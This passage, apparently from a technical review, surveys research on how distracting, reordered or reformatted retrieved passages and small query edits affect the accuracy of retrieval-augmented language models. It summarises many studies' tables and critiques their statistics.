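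Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, examined this distinction in the open-weight models Gemma 3 27B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-Next 80B. They took 200 questions from each of four well-known question sets and retrieved 20 passages for each question. GPT-5 picked out the relevant passages, which contain the answer or facts that support it, and the distracting ones. They took random passages from the search results for a different question.

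The researchers called a question easy for a model if the model answered it correctly without any passages, and hard if it did not. The table shows their results averaged over the three models and four question sets.

| Passages in the prompt | Right answers, easy questions | Right answers, hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant only | 87% | 62% |
| One relevant, three random | 85% | 59% |
| One relevant, three distracting | 81% | 48% |
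| All 20 retrieved | 87% | 53% |
| Distracting only | 27% | 5% |
| Random only | 16% | 3% |

Easy questions were defined as those the models answered correctly without passages, and hard questions as those they did not. Compared with that baseline, a relevant passage helped greatly on hard questions. Adding three random passages to the relevant one lowered the score only slightly, while adding three distracting ones lowered it by 14 points. With a relevant passage, the models got 13% of the easy questions wrong, but some of their original correct answers may have been lucky guesses that would have failed on any second attempt.

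Yeh and Li conclude that models handle all 20 passages well and that some systems therefore need less filtering. The averages for easy questions support this, but on hard questions, accuracy fell in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, and the average loss was 9 points. Part of the loss may come from questions for which none of the 20 passages was relevant. The individual results are also uncertain, because some hard groups contain only about 40 questions.

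Yeh and Li recorded the hidden state of the last prompt token to see what happened inside the models. Compared with a prompt containing no passage, random passages changed this state a lot, while relevant passages changed it only a little. Adding distracting or random passages to a prompt that already contained one relevant passage also changed the state little.

They also followed the state from layer to layer. In Llama 4, prompts with random passages had separated from the others by layer 23. Prompts with relevant and distracting passages remained mixed until about layer 35 and still overlapped at the final layer. The model thus seems to need less processing to detect that a passage is off-topic than to detect that an on-topic passage does not answer the question.

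Relevant passages move a model's hidden state only a little, and Yeh and Li interpret this as a sign that such passages mostly confirm what the model already knows and often fail to influence it on hard questions. The second claim is doubtful, because a relevant passage raised the share of right answers on hard questions from 0 to 62%. Even a small movement can change the answer if it goes in the right direction. The large movement caused by random passages may mainly reflect refusals, because a state that leads to "The passage does not say" has to differ from one that leads to a name. The models also refused more often when the state had moved far.

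### The instruction to answer only from the passages

Scores with random passages were low mainly because models refused to answer. On Trivia QA, Gemma 3 27B declined to answer 98% of the easy questions when the prompt contained one random passage. The base version, which has not been trained to follow instructions, answered 89% of its easy questions correctly in the same situation.

*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) shows how an instruction can produce such refusals. Fasolino gave a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B three passages per question and told it to answer only from them, or to reply "Not enough information" if they did not contain the answer. In a comparison without passages, he told the model to use its own knowledge. Each row of the table covers 147 runs.

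| Passages | Right answers | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| Three retrieved passages | 77.6% | 12.2% |
| None, own knowledge allowed | 83.7% | 0% |
| Three true but off-topic passages | 0% | 100% |

The model abstained in all 147 runs with off-topic passages, even though it knew most of the answers, because the prompt allowed only the reply "Not enough information" when the passages did not contain the answer. It also abstained when the search returned passages without the answer. Asked which team Kaepernick played for, the model correctly named the San Francisco 49ers without passages but abstained with the retrieved ones.

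The off-topic passages may not have been necessary for this result. The same instruction would probably have led to abstention without any passages, but Fasolino changed the instruction when he removed the passages. Separating the two effects would require a test with off-topic passages and permission to use outside knowledge. The 147 runs also cover only 37 different questions. If the questions are independent, a model with a true abstention rate of 92% would still abstain on all 37 about one time in 20.

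Whether abstaining counts as a failure depends on the purpose of the system. A company with a chatbot for questions about its contracts may prefer a refusal to an answer from the model's memory. A general assistant becomes less useful if added passages make it abstain on questions it would otherwise have answered correctly.

### What makes a passage distracting

Amiraz and colleagues use a similar instruction to measure how distracting a passage is. They give a model a question and one irrelevant passage, and tell it to write NO-RESPONSE if the passage does not contain the answer. The distracting effect of passage p for question q is

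DE(p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

A value near 0 means that the model treats the passage as useless, and a value near 1 means that it will almost certainly answer anyway. Computing the measure takes a single pass through the model and doesn't require generating an answer. A high value can mean either that the passage misled the model or that the model did not follow the instruction and answered from memory, so Amiraz and colleagues use the measure mainly to rank passages for the same question.

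They then tested whether the measure predicts mistakes when the gold passage is also in the prompt. They added either a weak distractor, with an effect below 0.2, or a hard one, with an effect above 0.8. The table shows accuracy for four of the seven models on Natural Questions.

| Model | Gold passage only | With a weak distractor | With a hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 3 3B | 78.5% | 74.1% | 67.1% |
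| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.6% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.4% | 80.4% | 73.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.1% | 80.1% | 75.2% |

Hard distractors lowered every model's score by between 6 and 11 points, even though the right answer was in the prompt. In one example, the question was which movie has the song "On the Road Again", and the gold passage named *Honeysuckle Rose*. The distractor described the song's first appearance in *Smokey and the Bandit II* as a popular misconception, but Falcon 3 3B still gave that movie as its answer.

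Passages that mention a wrong answer but mark it as uncertain were the most distracting of the four types that the researchers had a language model write. Passages that only covered a related topic were the least distracting. Real search results were often more distracting than the generated passages. Irrelevant passages near the top of the results distracted the models more than those further down, and the top ones were even more distracting after reranking. An irrelevant passage has to look very much like an answer to get past both the search engine and the reranker. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) found in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* that over 60% of questions had at least one highly distracting passage among the top ten results.

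Amiraz and colleagues argue that the distracting effect depends mainly on the passage, because the order of passages from most to least distracting is much the same across models. The size of the effect can still differ widely between models. The passage about *Smokey and the Bandit II* scored 1.00 with Falcon 3 3B and 0.04 with Llama 3.3 70B.

### How many passages to retrieve

Retrieving more passages raises the chance of including the gold passage but also brings in more distractors. Muthyam tested FLAN-T5-base, a small older model, on 500 questions, varying the number of passages from two to five. He scored the answers with F1, which ranges from 0, when an answer shares no words with the reference answer, to 1, when it contains exactly the same words.

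| Passages retrieved | Gold passage found | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.6% | 0.510 |
| 3 | 77.8% | 0.540 |
| 4 | 80.7% | 0.474 |
| 5 | 83.4% | 0.426 |

These figures are averages over several passage lengths. Retrieving five passages of 140 tokens included the gold passage for 85.0% of questions, the highest rate of any setting, and gave an F1 of 0.524. Retrieving three passages of 120 tokens included it for only 79.0% of questions but gave a higher F1 of 0.556.

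Distraction is only one possible reason. Going from four 140-token passages to five raised F1 from 0.322 to 0.524, which is hard to explain if extra passages simply distract the model. The software cut every input at 512 tokens, and the prompt placed the question after the passages. If the cut removed the end of a long prompt, as such cuts usually do, the model may have lost part of the question. Muthyam mentions truncation as a possible cause. His results show that finding the gold passage more often does not guarantee better answers, but they are weak evidence of how distracting a fourth or fifth passage is.

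*NanoKnow* (2026) includes the gold passage in every prompt, so its results don't depend on whether the search found it. A small model's accuracy fell from 44.7% with one distractor to 37.8% with four. The gold passage was always farthest from the question, so adding distractors also increased that distance.

More capable models can use more passages. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026), eight models looked for evidence of attacks in security data. The table shows recall, the share of the expected findings that a model reported.

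| Model | 1 passage | 3 passages | 7 passages | 14 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39% | 72% | 94% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40% | 68% | 81% | 78% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46% | 62% | 68% | 64% |

Here the findings were spread over several passages, so a single passage could not be enough. Even so, going from seven to 14 passages either didn't help these models or lowered their scores by a few points. In *A Unified Model and Document Representation for On-Device Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Killingback, Zamani and colleagues (2026) built very small models for phones and similar devices. Those models generally did best with a single compressed document.

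For some models, no passages at all would be better on average. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) divides questions into those a model can answer without retrieval and those it cannot. For a model with 7 billion parameters, 18.5% of the questions were of the known kind. Ordinary retrieved passages lowered accuracy on these by 51.2 points and raised it on the rest by 8.0 points. The net effect was

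0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 = −3.0 points

Separate results for known and unknown questions exaggerate the effect, because accuracy on known questions starts at 100% and can only fall, while accuracy on unknown questions starts at 0% and can only rise. The net change avoids this problem, and it was +4.2 points with passages chosen to contain the answer.

Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026), in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, found that retrieval improved Falcon 3 10B's answers on average on three question sets, but worsened its answers to more than 30% of the questions in one of them, HotpotQA. They measured the effect as the logarithm of the ratio of answer quality with retrieval to answer quality without it, using automatic similarity scores for quality. A slightly different phrasing can lower such a score, so the 30% probably includes answers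 that were still correct.

### Tests on more recent models

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) measured how Gemini 2.5 Pro and six other models handled added text in 11 tests. The text was a random document, a random chat history, or a look-alike document that a language model had written to fit the question without helping to answer it. The table shows the three tests that they classify as RAG.

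| Model and test | Nothing added | Random document | Look-alike document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, SealQA | 65.6% | 65.1% | 64.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MultihopRAG | 84.0% | 81.0% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MuSiQue | 87.3% | 85.0% | 37.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, SealQA | 60.4% | 53.4% | 37.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, MultihopRAG | 77.0% | 74.0% | 72.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, MuSiQue | 85.0% | 74.0% | 64.3% |

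Adding random documents lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by at most 3 points, but adding look-alike documents lowered it by about 50 points in two of the tests. These artificial look-alikes may be more misleading than the documents a search engine usually finds.

The study's headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, comes from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which is not one of the strongest models. The figure depends on a harmonic mean, which a single very low score can pull down, and this model scored 0.8% on one of the tool-use tests with look-alikes. With an ordinary average over the 11 tests, its score fell by about 45%, from 48.5% to 26.8%.

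Newer models have done better with distracting statements in logic problems. *QMFOL* (2026) compares accuracy on problems with no distracting rules to accuracy on problems with 20.

| Model | No distractors | 20 distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 98.1% | 96.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.9% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 68.1% | 54.7% |

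Adding distracting rules lowered GPT-5.4's score by 13 points without reasoning and by less than 2 with it. Adding 600 tokens of plainly unimportant text instead had hardly any effect, so the content of the additions mattered more than their length.

Unrelated text also does little harm when the task is to find facts in a short prompt. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) hid two facts among unrelated ones in about 2,000 tokens of text and asked a question that required both. Every frontier model tested gave the right answer and cited the right lines in at least 98 of 100 trials. In much longer prompts, *GraphNIAH* (2026) found no clear difference between types of filler text, such as essays, code and Wikipedia articles. On the paper's questions about networks, GPT-5.6-Luna scored between 41% and 50%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash between 72% and 88%.

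Larger models can handle some distractors worse than smaller ones, as *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) found with reference texts that contained sentences resembling instructions. In systems that search repeatedly, one distractor can also lead to the retrieval of more. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) describes chemistry questions on which the search settled on a similar but wrong group of compounds and kept retrieving text about it. Accuracy was 30.9% in those runs and 84.8% in the others, although harder questions may also be more likely to mislead the search.

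## How much do the order and format of the passages matter?

Reordering the same passages barely changes the average accuracy of current models, but it can change their answers to many individual questions. The format and style of a passage have a similar effect. In a large test of two small models, edits that kept a passage's meaning switched 4% to 17% of answers from right to wrong or wrong to right.

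### Five passages in 120 orders

In *Stable-RAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran two open-weight models with 8 billion parameters on all 120 possible orders of five passages. The passages were the top five Wikipedia results for each question. Together they came to fewer than 1,000 tokens, so the models did not have to search through a long text.

In a separate test on 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, the researchers kept the gold passage in one position and rearranged the other four. They measured the proportion of reorderings that led to a wrong answer, which they call the perturbation success rate. The table shows this rate for Llama 3 8B before and after the training described below.

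| Position of the gold passage | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50.8% | 71.4% | 81.9% | 85.5% | 84.4% |
| After Stable-RAG training | 28.3% | 54.7% | 67.3% | 72.6% | 73.0% |

The definition does not make clear whether these are percentages of orders or of questions. They are probably the percentages of questions that the model got wrong in at least one order. If they were percentages of orders, a model with such rates would be right only about a quarter of the time on shuffled passages, even with the gold passage among them. Yet another model in the paper, with almost the same average rate, got 38% of all questions right with shuffled passages, even though the search had found no gold passage for some of those questions.

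On this reading, the table shows how many questions fail in at least one order, but not how often they fail across orders. With the gold passage first, the other four passages have 24 possible orders. If each affected question fails in only one of them, the error rate is 50.8% / 24, or 2.1%. If each fails in all 24, the error rate is 50.8% and the order makes no difference. The actual rate must be between these two, because the researchers saw answers change with the order even when the gold passage came first.

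### Hidden states and training on disagreements

Zhang and colleagues also recorded the hidden state of the last prompt token for each of the 120 orders. States that led to different answers were mixed together in the early layers but separated in later layers into groups, one for each answer.

To measure this, the researchers grouped the states by similarity, had the model write an answer from the most central state of each group, and compared it with the answers from the rest of the group. In Llama 3 8B, the F1 score for the match rose from 69% at layer 8 to 84% at layer 32, the last one. In Qwen3 8B, it rose from 78% to 88%. Some of this separation is unavoidable, since different answers require different final states, but the grouping still lets researchers find most of the competing answers without generating all 120.

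The researchers used these competing answers as training data. They left out questions that the model got right in every order and taught it a preference for each of the others:

- If it was right in some orders, it should prefer its most frequent right answer to its most frequent wrong one.
- If it was always wrong although the passages contained the answer, it should prefer the right answer to "I don't know".
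- If it was always wrong and the passages did not contain the answer, it should prefer "I don't know" to its wrong answer.

The training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. It raised Llama 3 8B's average accuracy across three question sets and two search methods from 45.7% to 52.3%, and Qwen3 8B's from 48.1% to 50.3%.

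Only part of the gain comes from comparing orders. Ordinary DPO, which teaches the model to prefer right answers without comparing orders, brought Llama to 50.3%, so the new method accounts for about 2 of the 6.7 points gained. On one of the six combinations, ordinary DPO did slightly better. But the questions on which the orders disagreed were essential. When the researchers left them out of the training data, average accuracy with one of the search methods fell from 53.0% to 42.5%, below the original model's 45.1%.

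Training also reduced the sensitivity to order, but much of it remained. If the reading above is right, 73% of questions still had at least one order that led to a wrong answer with the gold passage last.

### Reordering in newer models

Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, tested 18 models available in May 2026. They gave each model the same material in six random orders and counted a flip if any of the six answers differed. They reordered three to six short passages in one test and two to six complete documents from a ranked list in another.

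| Model | Flips, short passages | Flips, ranked documents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24% | 11% |
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 23% | 26% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 34% | 29% |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 72% | 41% |

More capable models flipped less, but all of them flipped sometimes. A single reordering is less likely to change the answer than these figures suggest, because six answers form 15 pairs and a flip usually makes only some of those pairs disagree. If one answer differs from the other five, 5 pairs disagree, and if the answers split three against three, 9 do. With two competing answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 13% therefore means that two randomly chosen orders give different answers 4 to 8% of the time.

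Unlike most studies of prompt sensitivity, this one measured how often answers flip when the order stays the same. The researchers ran the two Gemini models six times on the same order at temperature 0 and subtracted that flip rate from the rate for different orders. They report that a substantial difference remained in the tests they verified, one of which involved short passages. They did not do this for Claude or ChatGPT, whose reasoning versions don't accept a temperature setting, so random sampling may account for some of those models' flips.

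Some of the flips may also be harmless, because the comparison uses the text of the short answers, after some normalization. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model changed its answer from "1913" to "introduced in April 1913", which a text comparison could count as a flip.

### Lost in the middle

Most research on passage order has focused on the narrower question of where in the prompt to put the gold passage, the one that contains the answer. Position bias is a model's tendency to use information better in some positions than in others. In the best-known example, *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models a question with 20 passages, including one gold passage, and varied the gold passage's position in the list.

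| Position of the gold passage | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.8% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 63.2% |
| Claude 1.3 | 59.9% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo did best when the passage containing the answer came first and worst when it was in the middle. It scored 56.1% with no passages at all, so giving it 20 passages with the answer in the middle was worse than giving it none. Claude 1.3 showed the same U-shaped pattern, but its score varied by only about 4 points across positions.

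The gap is much smaller in newer models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the test with 500 English questions. The best and worst positions differed by 2.1 points for GPT-5.2, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 6.8 for the small Qwen3 1.7B. The gaps were often larger in other languages, reaching 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic. The DeepSeek models' results varied less between positions when the models reasoned before answering.

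This version of the test was somewhat easier because the other 19 passages were random rather than search results for the question. That alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since Liu and colleagues still found the U-shape with random passages.

A 2-point gap in a test of this size may be due to chance rather than position bias. Suppose that moving the gold passage from any position to another changes whether the model answers correctly on 10% of questions, with as many gains as losses on average, so that no position is better than any other. With 500 questions, the best of five positions would still beat the worst by about 2.3 points on average.

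### Possible causes of the U-shape

Liu and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations for the U-shape. It remained when they shuffled the other passages and told the model that the order was random, so it did not depend on an assumption that the best search results come first. It also appeared in a model that had not been trained to follow instructions. Repeating the question before the passages made little difference, although the same change made the models almost perfect at looking up a value in a long list.

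Other researchers have looked for the cause in the design of the models. Each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, a restriction called causal masking. Suppose a prompt has three tokens, and each layer replaces every token's state with the average of its own state and all earlier ones. After one layer, the last token depends equally on all three tokens. After two layers, the first token's share is 61%, because it also reaches the last token through the second.

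| Influence on the last token after two layers | 1st token | 2nd token | 3rd token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging only | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| Half averaging, half old state | 32% | 24% | 44% |

The second row adds residual connections, which carry each token's previous state past the layer unchanged. They strengthen the last token's influence on itself, and the middle token ends up with the smallest share of the influence.

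*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) derived formulas for this simplified model with any number of layers. The formulas' predictions had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the influence of each position in an untrained 24-layer version of Qwen2 0.5B. The U-shape is therefore present before training. Training preserved the overall shape but added sharp peaks at the boundaries between documents.

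The theories differ on the role of positional encodings, which mark each token's position. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) attributes the advantage of early tokens to causal masking and the advantage of nearby ones to these encodings. Chowdhury found that removing the encodings from the untrained model made no difference. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) combines causal masking, residual connections and positional encodings.

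Chowdhury acknowledges that a token's influence on the last state is not the same as the model's accuracy. The small gaps for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4 suggest that training can largely overcome any bias the design creates, at least with 20 short passages.

### Position bias with real search results

Most tests of position bias move a single gold passage among mostly harmless passages. Real search results can contain several gold passages or none, and they often include a convincing distractor. Cuconasu and colleagues compared the two situations.

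In their controlled test, Qwen 2.5 7B scored between 79.0% and 82.7%, depending on where the gold passage appeared among four weak distractors. Other models varied by up to about 5 points. Position affected distractors in the same way. A hard distractor was more distracting at the beginning or end of the list than in the middle.

The researchers then gave the models the top five reranked results of a real search, arranged in five ways. Two arrangements used the results of the controlled test. One put the highest-ranked passages in the positions where the model had used gold passages best, and the other put them where distractors had done the least harm.

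| Order of the passages | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best result first | 68.5% | 69.1% | 74.3% |
| Best result last, next to the question | 71.3% | 69.6% | 74.4% |
| Random | 71.0% | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Favoring gold passages | 71.7% | 69.6% | 74.3% |
| Limiting distractors | 70.8% | 69.3% | 75.5% |

None of the arrangements differed significantly from a random order. Cuconasu and colleagues explain that gold passages and hard distractors both tend to rank near the top, so moving the top results to a favorable position helps the model use the gold passage but also makes the distractor more harmful.

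Position also had little effect in Iratni, Boughanem and Dkaki's *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), which tested questions that required facts from two to four passages. With five passages in the prompt, the model's answer exactly matched the reference answer 54.5% of the time when the relevant passages came first, 53.9% when they were in the middle and 55.7% when they came last. The paper recommends putting relevant passages near the end, but a system that knew which passages were relevant could leave out the others.

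### Small average effects and many flips

Reordering the passages, like adding a space, can correct some answers and make others wrong, so that the gains and losses in accuracy cancel out. Studies of position bias measure the net change in accuracy, but a user who asks a single question cares whether that one answer changes.

Average accuracy doesn't show how many questions a model gets right only when the passages are in certain orders. *Towards Order Fairness* (2026) sorts questions into those that a model gets right in every order, in some orders and in no order. A model with an average accuracy of 70% might get 70 of 100 questions right in every order and the other 30 always wrong. Another model with the same average might get 40 right in every order and the other 60 right in half of the orders.

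*A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) found that when a Llama model reasoned before answering multiple-choice questions, it almost stopped favoring particular answer positions overall, but the order of the options still affected its answers to individual questions. A measure of its position preference fell from 5.56 to 0.81, while its flip rate hardly changed, from 54.7% to 53.3%.

The best passage order can differ between questions because each question has its own distractors and its own logit gap. Moving a passage to the end may help when it contains the answer and hurt when it contains a plausible mistake. If the two most likely answers are nearly tied, a small shift in attention can change which one the model gives. Reordering helps on some questions and hurts on others, so the effects mostly cancel out in the average.

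### Thirteen ways to present the same passage

The same information can reach a model as plain text, as a web page or as a database record. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features*, tested whether this matters. Their framework, SURE, makes 13 kinds of edit to a passage, in five groups:

- style: simpler or more complex language
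- source: a paraphrase by a larger model or by the tested model itself
- sentence order: reversed, random, or arranged by a language model
- format: JSON, HTML, YAML or Markdown
- metadata: a date or a web address that indicates the source

The researchers took 1,000 questions from Natural Questions and paired each with 100 Wikipedia passages, putting one passage in each prompt. They kept a pair only if a language model judged that the original and edited passages implied each other. They also required gold passages to keep the exact wording of the answer, and discarded other passages if the edit had accidentally added that wording. Between 79,000 and 99,000 pairs remained for each kind of edit.

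For every pair, they checked whether the model's answer was right before and after the edit. The lose rate is the share of answers that went from right to wrong, the win rate is the share that went from wrong to right, and the robustness rate is the share that stayed right or stayed wrong. The table covers gold passages for questions that the models could also answer without a passage. For the two metadata edits, the researchers tested dates before and after the end of the model's training data, and addresses belonging to Wikipedia and Twitter.

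| Edit | Lose rate, Llama 3.1 8B | Win rate, Llama 3.1 8B | Robustness rate, Llama 3.1 8B | Robustness rate, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler language | 7.8% | 9.2% | 83.0% | 85.0% |
| More complex language | 6.0% | 8.4% | 85.6% | 87.4% |
| Paraphrase by a larger model | 5.9% | 7.7% | 86.4% | 87.6% |
| Paraphrase by the tested model | 6.6% | 8.4% | 85.0% | 87.1% |
| Sentences reversed | 5.1% | 4.1% | 90.8% | 89.3% |
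| Sentences in random order | 3.9% | 2.9% | 93.2% | 91.9% |
| Sentences arranged by a model | 3.2% | 2.8% | 93.9% | 93.2% |
| JSON | 7.0% | 4.7% | 88.3% | 88.5% |
| HTML | 11.9% | 3.7% | 84.5% | 87.0% |
| YAML | 5.3% | 4.8% | 89.9% | 90.9% |
| Markdown | 2.3% | 5.5% | 92.2% | 92.5% |
| Earlier date | 2.1% | 2.1% | 95.8% | 94.9% |
| Later date | 2.0% | 2.1% | 95.9% | 94.9% |
| Wikipedia address | 2.1% | 4.4% | 93.5% | 92.3% |
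| Twitter address | 2.3% | 3.6% | 94.1% | 93.6% |

All four kinds of rewriting corrected more of Llama's answers than they spoiled, whether they made the language simpler or more complex. Markdown raised Llama's accuracy from 63.9% to 67.0% but slightly lowered Mistral's. With YAML, accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point, although 10% of the answers switched.

HTML lowered accuracy the most, by 8 points for Llama and almost 6 for Mistral. The prompt told the models to copy the answer from the passage, or to write NO-RES if it was not there. HTML may have made them choose NO-RES more often. When the passage did not contain the answer, Llama still gave the right one in 3.9% of cases with plain text, but in only 1.6% with HTML. The format of a passage, like the format of the user's prompt, can thus affect whether a model attempts an answer.

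The date and address edits seem to have started from the HTML version, because accuracy before these edits matches accuracy with HTML. Their rates therefore show the effect of adding metadata to text that already has HTML markup, not the combined effect of markup and metadata.

### Hard cases and larger models

To test more models, Yang and colleagues built a smaller benchmark from cases in which both Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B had switched between right and wrong answers. The table shows average robustness rates on these deliberately hard cases, so its figures can't be compared with the rates above.

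| Edit | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 72B | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 10.0% | 78.5% | 96.5% | 84.5% |
| Source | 15.5% | 76.0% | 93.6% | 87.3% |
| Sentence order | 20.0% | 88.6% | 95.6% | 83.3% |
| Format | 24.0% | 92.5% | 94.0% | 87.0% |
| Metadata | 94.0% | 95.0% | 96.5% | 87.5% |

The Llama column also provides an unplanned check for noise. Llama's answer had already flipped in every one of these cases, so its robustness rates would be zero if all the flips were repeatable. On style, it flipped again in 90% of cases, which suggests the edit had a real effect. On metadata, it flipped again in only 6%, so most of the original flips may have been variation between runs, unless the second test used a different setup. The researchers ran the models at a temperature of 0.1 and don't report how often answers changed when the prompt stayed the same.

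Larger models were generally more robust. Within the Qwen 2.5 series, robustness mostly rose with size up to 32 billion parameters, then fell at 72 billion for style, source and sentence order. GPT-4o kept the same result in only 89% of cases when the edit added a Twitter address.

Reasoning did not help in this test. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, had lower rates than DeepSeek-V3, the model it is based on. Li and colleagues, by contrast, found steadier results for reasoning models when they moved the gold passage. But the two studies measure different things, and accuracy can be the same in every position even when individual answers change. Long reasoning also gives two runs more chances to diverge, so without repeated runs it is impossible to tell how much of R1's variation came from the edits.

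Yang and colleagues repeated the measurement with questions from TriviaQA and web pages found through Bing, without selecting hard cases. Llama's robustness rates ranged from 87.5% for style to 97.0% for metadata. The rates changed by at most 4 points when a language model judged the answers, rather than a program that searched them for the right words, so rigid scoring does not explain the flips.

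### Attention and training

The researchers also measured attention from the last token of the question to the answer in the passage. The edits changed this attention more when the result switched than when it stayed the same, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.046, with 50 examples in each group). Attention to the answer fell by about 6% when a right answer became wrong, but it also fell by about 5% when the result stayed the same. Loss of attention to the answer is therefore a weak explanation for the errors.

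As a remedy, Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on more than 30,000 examples made from unstable cases. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to give the right answer with both the original and the edited passage. DPO trained it to prefer the right answer over its earlier wrong one, again with both passages. The table shows robustness rates on the TriviaQA questions, which were not used to make the training data.

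| Edit | Original model | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 87.5% | 88.5% | 94.5% |
| Source | 93.5% | 91.5% | 94.5% |
| Sentence order | 93.0% | 95.0% | 97.3% |
| Format | 90.8% | 96.3% | 95.8% |
| Metadata | 97.0% | 99.0% | 98.0% |

On the hard cases from Wikipedia, both methods raised the rates to at least 94%, but those cases resembled the training examples. The gains on TriviaQA are smaller and give a better idea of what to expect elsewhere. DPO improved all five rates there by 1 to 7 points. A model that always gives the same wrong answer would also have a robustness rate of 100%, so these figures would be more convincing if the researchers had reported accuracy too.

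## How does a small change in the question alter what is retrieved?

In a RAG system, editing the question can change the answer both because the model reads a different question and because the search may return different passages.

### The cut-off

The search program, or retriever, scores every passage in a collection against the question and keeps the k passages with the highest scores. There are two main kinds. Sparse retrievers such as BM25 look for exact matches between the words of the question and those of the passage. Dense retrievers use a neural network to turn each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. They often compare two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them:

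cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

A typo in the question keeps the misspelled word from matching anything in a sparse retriever and changes the question's embedding in a dense one. A single emoticon in the question can largely determine which texts some systems retrieve.

Suppose a system keeps three passages (k = 3), and a user misspells one word.

| Passage | Score, original question | Score, question with typo |
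|---|---|---|
| A | 0.781 | 0.779 |
| B | 0.745 | 0.744 |
| C | 0.712 | 0.710 |
| D | 0.710 | 0.712 |

The model now receives D instead of C. If C was the gold passage, the answer is no longer in the prompt. The scores of C and D correspond to angles of about 44.6 and 44.8 degrees, so a typo that turns the question's embedding by a fifth of a degree, away from C and toward D, is enough to change their order.

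As with near ties between tokens, the effect depends on the gap between scores. A change of 0.002 can't remove passage A, which is 0.07 above the cut-off. With k = 4, the model would receive both C and D, though in a different order, and only a fifth passage with a nearly equal score could displace one of them.

### Five kinds of edit and four retrievers

Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, measured how often editing a question pushes gold passages out of the results. They made five versions of each question for each kind of edit. GPT-4o added redundant information, made the tone more formal or made the question more ambiguous, while a program put typos into 10% or 25% of the words. The questions came from HotpotQA, Natural Questions (NQ) and the biomedical set BioASQ, and the collections searched held 2.7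 to 15 million passages.

The researchers tested two dense retrievers, BGE and Contriever, and two versions of BM25. The table shows recall for BGE and for the BM25 version that ignores titles. Recall here is the share of gold passages that appeared among the first five results.

| Questions and retriever | Original | Redundant | Formal | Ambiguous | 10% typos | 25% typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
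| HotpotQA, BGE | 71.8% | 66.9% | 69.3% | 64.5% | 62.9% | 47.8% |
| HotpotQA, BM25 | 60.8% | 44.7% | 54.2% | 49.4% | 54.3% | 41.9% |
| NQ, BGE | 64.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% | 51.6% | 50.0% | 34.4% |
| NQ, BM25 | 35.9% | 23.6% | 32.8% | 23.6% | 25.9% | 17.1% |
| BioASQ, BGE | 36.1% | 33.0% | 34.8% | 30.2% | 30.4% | 27.8% |
| BioASQ, BM25 | 45.2% | 25.0% | 37.9% | 33.4% | 35.9% | 29.9% |

Not all of these edits are trivial. An ambiguous version may replace "rapper" with "artist", which removes information. The redundant version of a short question about the dates of the Cannes film festival is several lines long and mentions actors, industry professionals and a picturesque city.

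BM25 lost between 26% and 45% of its original recall when redundant wording was added to the question, and BGE lost between 7% and 15%. A likely reason is that BM25 can match each added word to passages unrelated to the festival's dates, while an embedding represents the question as a whole and changes less when the additions are on the same topic.

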